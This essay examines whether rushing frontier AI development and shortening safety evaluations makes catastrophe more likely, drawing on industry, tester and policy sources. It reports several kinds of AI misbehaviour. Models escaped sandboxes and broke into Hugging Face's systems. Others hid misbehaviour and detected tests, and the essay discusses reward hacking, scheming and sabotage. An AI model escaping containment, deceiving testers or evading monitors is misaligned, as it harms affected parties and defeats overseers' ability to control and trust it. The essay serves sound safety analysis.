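# Does rushing AI development and skipping safety evaluations make catastrophe more likely?

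## What counts as haste, and what are safety evaluations for?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Even people who do this testing doubt whether it can keep up with AI progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several risk management practices. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which covers a model released only to selected partners in spring 2026, called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

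The claim that rushing makes catastrophe more likely is hard to assess, partly because "rushing" can mean several things and partly because a model passes through many stages where someone could check it or fail to.

### From training to release

Development starts with pretraining, in which a company trains a large neural network to predict text, most of it from the internet. The network learns a great deal about language, facts and computer code this way. The earliest safeguard is to filter the data before training begins, for example by removing detailed material on pathogens. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, lists this filtering as one of five safeguards in current use.

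Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model can earn a high score without doing the job, which developers call reward hacking, and training then reinforces that behavior. Realistic practice also requires tools, and a model that can run code can do damage long before customers use it.

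Developers therefore save copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and test those. They also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to learn what the model could do for someone who got round its refusals. They confine the model's code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and monitor what happens inside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the company's Sol model. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, so safety checks can take hardware as well as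 time away from research.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model, often well before the public can. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before this step, because it feared the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. The review went well. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because long-running tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a single day. The institute, a US think tank, still considers testing before deployment necessary, but no longer thinks it can be the main means of control.

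Release is the last stage. The developer evaluates the version it plans to ship, invites outside testers, and adds protections such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. It may at first give access only to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's checks in a similar order, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. Checks can also continue after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

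A developer can be hasty before it releases a model, because models can cause harm during development. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." If he is right, a developer can't make up for careless training by testing longer at the end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before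 they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

### What the checks consist of

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a simple example. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. The difference measures how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

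That experiment concerns ability. Other evaluations examine conduct, such as whether a model misleads its users or tries to evade supervision when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work into fixed sets of tests, monitoring in training and in use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, an effort called elicitation. If elicitation is poor, a capable model looks harmless.

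A safety evaluation reduces risk only by informing decisions about whether to continue training, which safeguards to add, and who gets access. Even a month of careful testing protects nobody if its results couldn't have changed any of these decisions.

This is why developers write safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance) and state which safeguards the company will need once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In computer security, a model counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced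 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for an upcoming model, Astra, so it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

The companies wrote these frameworks for themselves and can rewrite them. OpenAI was already revising its own that August because models were reaching levels the company had mostly imagined in 2023, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* examines the substantially different framework that replaced it in February 2026. According to the same study, company frameworks have served as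 a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so they are no longer purely private promises.

Some dangers lie outside the model, so testing the model won't find them. A design audit looks for them by reviewing how a company builds, trains, secures and supervises a system. Suppose a company believes it has cut its training environment off from the internet, but a forgotten shared server still offers a way out. Somebody has to inspect the network to find that server. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did this kind of work on its own systems, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back standing access rights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes an even wider scope for auditors, covering the model, the surrounding system and the company's governance.

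Outsiders have so far done narrower reviews. Before launching gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it in dangerous skills to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The exchange took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

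The public learns about most of this from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that during outside testing the model had used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. A system card is the company's own account, and readers have limited means of checking it.

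### What would count as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or comparable damage to society. Legal definitions can start much lower. The one Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The two main routes to catastrophe are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use a model to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking the computers that essential services depend on. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, perhaps by sabotaging the training or testing of its successors, and people can no longer correct it.

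No AI model has caused harm on the larger scale, so any estimate of how haste affects the odds of catastrophe has to rest on smaller failures, evidence from other industries and argument.

### Three meanings of haste

A company can rush by skipping or shortening the checks on a particular system. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. How much time is enough depends on the system, since two days may be plenty for a small update but far too little for a model that can work unattended for a week.

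Haste can also mean moving quickly from one level of capability to the next, however long each check takes. Anthropic's framework offers a way to quantify this. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, which Anthropic calculates as a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. Safety researchers would then have one year to understand advances that would otherwise have arrived over two.

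Racing concerns motive. Developers race when there is a reward for being first, so each gains by moving faster than its rivals. A racing company may still test carefully if a public failure would drive customers away, and a company may cut tests to meet a budget or an investor's deadline even when it has no rivals.

A firm could spend three years on a single model and still test it badly, if it examined the model for a month with only written questions and never with tools. Another firm could release a model every two months and test well, if it monitored each training run, gave outsiders early access and held back any model that crossed a threshold.

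At Anthropic, for example, a rule meant to ensure frequent testing made the tests worse. The company's original framework required evaluations every three months. In a 2024 review, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late; the extra days had improved the elicitation. Anthropic (2026) explains that it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. But the 2024 review also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answered, which a longer deadline alone doesn't fix. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, although it was judging its own conduct.

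Still, the different kinds of haste reinforce one another. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most concrete tests that they could no longer measure its limits, and Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. So a big jump in capability can weaken a check even when the company spends just as long on it.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says rushing AI development makes catastrophe more likely may be making as many as three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

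One claim is that skipping or shortening the checks on a system makes that system more dangerous. Cases in which a check found a serious fault that the developer then fixed would support this, as would accidents that a longer check would probably have prevented. The claim would be weaker if evaluations rarely changed any decision, or if extra testing found nothing new because models behave differently when they detect a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognise evaluations. The Hugging Face breach also complicates the claim, because the harm happened during a test.

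The claim that competition makes developers skip checks needs separate evidence. The best evidence would be testing periods that shrink when a rival is about to release something, or internal records in which managers cite a competitor as the reason for skipping checks. The claim would look weak if companies without close rivals skipped just as many checks, or if developers did more checks as competition increased. Researchers would also need to rule out other causes. The testers who spoke to Axios complained of expensive computing and restricted access as well as short deadlines. Chan attributed all three problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

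The broadest claim is that faster progress raises the total risk over the whole period in which AI becomes more powerful. This is more plausible if safety knowledge takes years to build and more money can't speed that up, or if most of the danger lies in each step up to a model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is less plausible if the danger depends mainly on how long dangerous models exist, because slower progress could lengthen that time. It is also less plausible if companies spend the extra time on something other than safety, or if careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them.

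A person can consistently accept the claim about checks and reject the one about overall speed. Anthropic comes close to this position. It defends strong safeguards but warns that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This warning has much less force against a slowdown that all the leading developers join. OpenAI was asking for roughly that by October 2026, when it called for companies and governments to act together to keep safety level with capabilities.

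## How does a skipped or shortened check raise the risk?

A safety check prevents harm only if testers have a test that could reveal a model's dangerous property, they have enough time to run it well, and someone with the authority to act hears the result and decides differently because of it. If any of these conditions fails, the company does what it would have done without the test.

Rushing can let a dangerous flaw through at any stage, from training to the release decision. In an invented example, a coding model switches off the logs that record its actions, but only on jobs that last more than a day. It may have learned to do this because a hurried developer trained it with a grader that nobody had checked. If all the company's tests last an hour, they will miss the behaviour. If the company has a longer test but only four days until launch, testers may finish two runs and skim the results.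 A tester who does spot the problem may report to a manager whose job is to launch on time. If the chief executive hears about it the night before an announced release, she may ship the model and promise a fix.

Companies can decide in advance who should be told about serious safety findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list four arrangements for serious findings by outside evaluators: no formal procedure, a report to a senior employee responsible for safety, a report to an independent body such as the board, or a report to a government body. They recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. Without such a rule, a tester facing a deadline has to work out whom to tell, and may not get an answer until after the launch.

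Even a prompt warning helps only if it influences decisions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early case for this kind of testing, stressed this point. In September 2026, frontier companies promised outside evaluators much deeper access, similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

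Developers do sometimes catch a problem and act on it. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for long periods without giving up, and this sometimes led the model to break out of its sandbox. According to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, staff noticed because they had kept the model's use limited and monitored. They paused access, built new evaluations from what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

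### What a week of testing is worth

A small calculation shows how much time can matter. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 10% of new models have some dangerous property and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If a model does have such a property, the chance that *t* weeks of testing will find it is

1 − exp(−*t*/4)

Each week of testing then finds about 22% of the faults that earlier weeks missed.

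In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. One week of testing finds 22 of them. The other 78 pass along with the 900 safe models, so a model that passes has a 78 in 978 chance of being dangerous, or about 8.0%. Eight weeks of testing would find 86 and miss 14, which lowers that chance to 14 in 914, or about 1.5%. In this example, a company that cuts its testing from eight weeks to one makes a model that passes more than five times as likely to be dangerous.

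This assumes that tests would find every dangerous property if they ran for long enough. If they instead miss 30% of dangerous properties however long they run, a model that passes still has about an 8.6% chance of being dangerous after one week of testing and 4.2% after eight. More testing can't lower the risk below about 3.2%, because 30 of the 1,000 models have faults that testing will never reveal.

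| Weeks of testing | Risk after a pass, if tests can find every fault | Risk after a pass, if 30% of faults escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 3.4% |

Longer testing lowers the risk in both versions, but in the less favourable one the benefit soon levels off. Going from one week to eight halves the risk, while another eight weeks lowers it by less than a percentage point. If a company wrongly believed its tests could find every problem, it would estimate the risk at 1.5% after a pass at eight weeks, when the true figure was nearly three times that.

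The table's figures also apply only if the company holds back every model that fails. If it held back only half of them, eight weeks of testing would cut the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 10% to 5.7%, even with tests that can find every fault. A company that always held back failing models would reach 5.7% in a little over two weeks. If managers have already decided to launch regardless of the results, the chance stays at 10% however long the testing lasts.

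There is good reason to think some faults escape detection. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a kind that may be rare and depend on circumstances. A model might consider seizing more resources only once it is clearly working in the real world, where it can reach more computing power and deals with more people. An audit might never reproduce those conditions.

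Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that current evaluations fundamentally do not work. No finite set of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in frontier models for months after release. He also calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless" because the results can be trusted only if the model lacks the ability and the inclination to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish.

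Häggström is right that a pass cannot prove a model safe, but "useless" is too strong, because evidence short of proof can still be valuable. In the less favourable version of the example, eight weeks of testing more than halves the risk. A failed test is also informative, since a model that breaks into a computer during an evaluation has shown that it can. His argument is much stronger under the standard he proposes, which requires developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. If a company released twenty models, each at the 3.2% floor, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that at least one had a dangerous property would be about 48%. A dangerous property isn't yet a catastrophe, but few people would say that those odds demonstrate safety. His argument doesn't support skipping tests, because he thinks companies should stop building more powerful models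 altogether.

### Why careful testing takes weeks

Much of the time a check takes goes on elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let up to 12 models use far more tokens than usual on seven sets of hard tasks. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A higher limit also added about 12 points on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but almost nothing on one set of programming tasks and one set of medical questions.

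The hacking tasks are the closest to a catastrophic risk, and on one set of them all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that fixed token budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do, so a rushed evaluation is most misleading for the models most likely to be dangerous.

According to the same experiments, running many short attempts at once to save time helps least on tasks where the model has to keep working in one environment, such as a computer whose files it changes as it goes. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, so even a company with plenty of money can't do it all at once.

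Some testing also needs people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a web form that asks it to prove it is human. A person can clear such obstacles by hand in a few long trials, but hardly in hundreds. The paper adds that standard tests can also overstate ability, because a task defined precisely enough to test can also be used for training.

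Testers may need to build a new test first. A test becomes saturated when its scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a stopgap for when models improve faster than anyone can develop and validate replacements. Testers would estimate a new model's ability from the full records of its attempts at the old test, using models of known ability for comparison. A proper replacement can be expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking test, built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

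Then someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. A disturbing transcript isn't conclusive by itself. Anthropic's researchers also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. They caution that when one model fails less often than another, they may not have found the set-up that would make it fail. AI can help with the reading, but Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

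Testers must also choose which version of the model to study. An early snapshot lets them start sooner, but later training may change the model. The final version is the one that matters to customers, but it exists only when the company is almost ready to launch. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls this the biggest practical objection to testing before release, because each day spent testing the final version delays the launch by a day. Deadline pressure is greatest at this stage, even if evaluators have prepared their tools months ahead.

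### When a model recognises the test

More testing time helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might then behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represent test prompts and real prompts differently.

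These results concern what models can recognise, and the evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described experiments that directly altered a model's awareness of being tested. Covert bad behaviour became more common when researchers removed that awareness and less common when they added it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who describe recognising a test and acting on that recognition as abilities that vary independently.

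The findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes a passage from the system card saying that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor did, but that other analysis suggested it could often tell when it was being tested. If so, counting the times a model mentions a test is a poor way to measure how often it notices one.

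Apollo Research received two early snapshots of the same model on 24 and 26 January. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo gave the model's strong awareness that it was being tested as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. If Apollo had reported only that the model behaved well, readers might have trusted the result too much. The UK's AI Security Institute reported encouraging results for two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But it added that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

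In the worked example, a model's awareness of being tested would increase the share of faults that escape, however long testing lasts. Repeating the same tests for an extra week would then add little, but an extra week could still be valuable if testers used it to make the scenarios more realistic or to examine the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues, cited in the *Calibrated Instrument* study, trained a model to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack the access to a model's internals that this method requires.

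Researchers can also estimate how much their checks miss by planting faults and seeing which ones the checks find. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, to study whether its pre-release audits would expose them. This is a sensible way to replace an invented figure, such as 30%, with a measurement. But these models sabotaged overtly, so catching them is weak evidence that the audits would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

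### Harm before the release check

Hobbhahn objects to relying on release checks because they may come too late. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in the post quoted by Axios. The worked example omits this danger by treating the weeks of testing as harmless. If a model can cause damage while people are studying it, they learn more with each extra week of testing, but the model also has more opportunities to do damage.

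METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a broader version of the argument eighteen months before the Hugging Face breach. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. A test just before release does not prevent any of this. Häggström adds the case of a model persuasive enough to manipulate its testers. They would need to rule out that ability before they began testing, but they could only do so by testing.

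This strengthens the case for checking earlier. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, though it still regards tests before release as probably necessary. The sandbox and the monitoring therefore need their own checks too. A developer that builds a test environment in a rush has skipped a safety step, even if it then tests the model there for months.

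Design audits can find weaknesses in safeguards that tests of a model's behaviour miss. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A perfectly behaved model would have passed every behavioural test, leaving those weaknesses in place for a later model to exploit. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model that might secretly work against it: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitoring would detect any reasoning about it. Only the second claim rests mainly on the evaluations described so far.

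An audit of training can also catch a fault that the finished model no longer shows. Suppose staff notice hostile reasoning in a snapshot and respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough rounds the reasoning may look harmless while the underlying tendency remains, and a test of the final version would find nothing. A reviewer with the earlier snapshots and a record of each fix could see what had happened. Apollo Research argues that such reviews can run alongside training, so they needn't delay the release. It is very uncertain, though, whether scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, is easier to detect during training. Apollo also plans to carry out these reviews itself, so it has an interest in the answer.

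If an audit could find half of the faults that escape the tests in the worked example, the floor would fall from 3.2% to about 1.6%, which no further weeks of the same testing could achieve. But audits take time too, and people can rush them. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. A longer attempt began that autumn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in November, announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of that work.

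## Have AI developers cut the time they spend on testing?

Outside testers had far less time with OpenAI's new models in 2025 than with GPT-4 two years earlier, and in 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. It is much harder to say whether developers now do less testing in total, since none of them publishes a running record of the hours it spends. OpenAI says it tested the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, more intensively than those of any earlier release.

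### The reports about GPT-4 and o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the paper they had "just days" for work that would normally get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while o3, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

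The testers also said that OpenAI had mostly skipped a kind of test it had committed to running, which checks whether specially trained versions of its models could help someone develop a biological weapon. These tests require custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, included such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for anything newer. This is arguably a worse failing than the short deadline, because allowing more time before launch wouldn't reveal this risk if OpenAI didn't run the test.

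OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. A former employee had criticised the company for testing snapshots instead of the finished model, and OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, an AI industry publication, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. In these replies, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing but didn't give a different figure for its length.

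The accounts of eight people close to the work are good evidence that something changed, though all eight are anonymous and describe one company. One tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. But the comparison with GPT-4 makes the fall in testing time look more sudden than it was. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, and could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities because so many of the models' failures looked fixable. In February 2025, METR got a snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Short testing periods were therefore already common by the time of o3, and GPT-4 may have been the exception.

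METR's remarks on testing o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini, are the best single piece of evidence from this period because they come from a named organisation describing its own work. In a passage that appears in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected the models to score higher with more effort. However, these remarks cover only the time METR had, and OpenAI's own staff could start earlier.

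### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, developers also published less about their safety testing, or published it later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

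Google may have finished every test before March and been slow to write up the model card. But during the weeks without a card, users had no way to find out what the company had checked, and a launch by a developer that had skipped the tests would have looked the same from outside.

In 2025, companies decided for themselves whether to publish a card. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The watchdog group The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken this law by failing to publish the required reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

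### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the company's earlier promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as GovAI explains. This change often comes up in discussions of testing time, but it concerns what happens after a test, not how long the test lasts.

In its place, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the company's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model used to be one of Anthropic's own future requirements, but it is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

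Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that, as described earlier, a careful company that paused alone might let careless ones take the lead. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gives a problem with testing itself as a reason for the change. In the post announcing it, the company explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. To learn more, the company supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Rapid development therefore weakened the trial without anyone having to cut it short.

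Anthropic still says it will delay a model that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, but only in two situations. If it has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads the field, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, where a firm promise to stop would have mattered most.

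But the old promise was weaker than it looked. GovAI notes that a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the new version at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models that only its staff can use.

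That seems a fair judgement on transparency, but a bad test result is still less likely to stop a launch than before. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

### The testers' complaints of 2026

Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers now got days instead of weeks, but it didn't name the testers or the companies they worked with, or give dates for particular models. This makes it weaker evidence about testing time than the Financial Times story, but it is more useful on the conditions testers worked under. Testers often had to share one connection to a model with other groups, and the developer capped its use, so they ran out of allowance before finishing a large evaluation. A week of this access could easily allow less testing than a day of unrestricted use.

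Testers also lacked good tests. Cisco, the networking company, had just built an internal test for its security models because existing tests could no longer measure them. Its chief AI scientist told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking".

Testers may complain less than they could. In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts require testers to get written approval before publishing their work and to keep what they learn from an unreleased model confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and check facts, and that it never ties payment to results.

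When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for such work, as it states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still needs the companies to give it access. Testing groups have an interest in longer contracts and better access, though, so anonymous complaints about contract length or access deserve some caution.

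### How the companies compare

The most recent comparison across the industry is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, including a group on risk assessment, which includes testing.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
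|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

OpenAI came first for risk assessment, but so narrowly that Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade. The reviewers credited OpenAI's broad set of evaluations and its use of varied outside testers. OpenAI had been at the centre of the reports a year earlier, in 2025. Those reports could still be right, because a company can shorten its tests and still do more of them than its competitors, and the panel compared companies with each other, not with their own past practice.

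The differences between companies are larger than any change the index records over time. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's evaluations had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could do AI research, and xAI had no procedure linking dangerous results to release decisions. The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came near certain danger levels.

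These grades are averages of expert opinion and don't measure how long companies spent testing. The evidence came from public documents and a voluntary survey, so a company that tested thoroughly but disclosed little would probably score badly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, too early to cover GPT-5.6 or the breach at Hugging Face.

### Evidence that testing has grown

METR's list of its evaluations suggests that outside testing has at least become more common. The list includes one evaluation done in partnership with developers in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. It includes only two from the start of 2026 to late September, but by then METR was also doing the deeper work described earlier, such as attacking a company's monitoring system.

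Outside testers have also gained deeper access. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had outside groups assess the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computers. Some groups could test versions without safeguards or read the model's private reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both kinds of access, along with answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's own practices. METR described overt faults in the model, including attempts to hide misbehaviour, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents.

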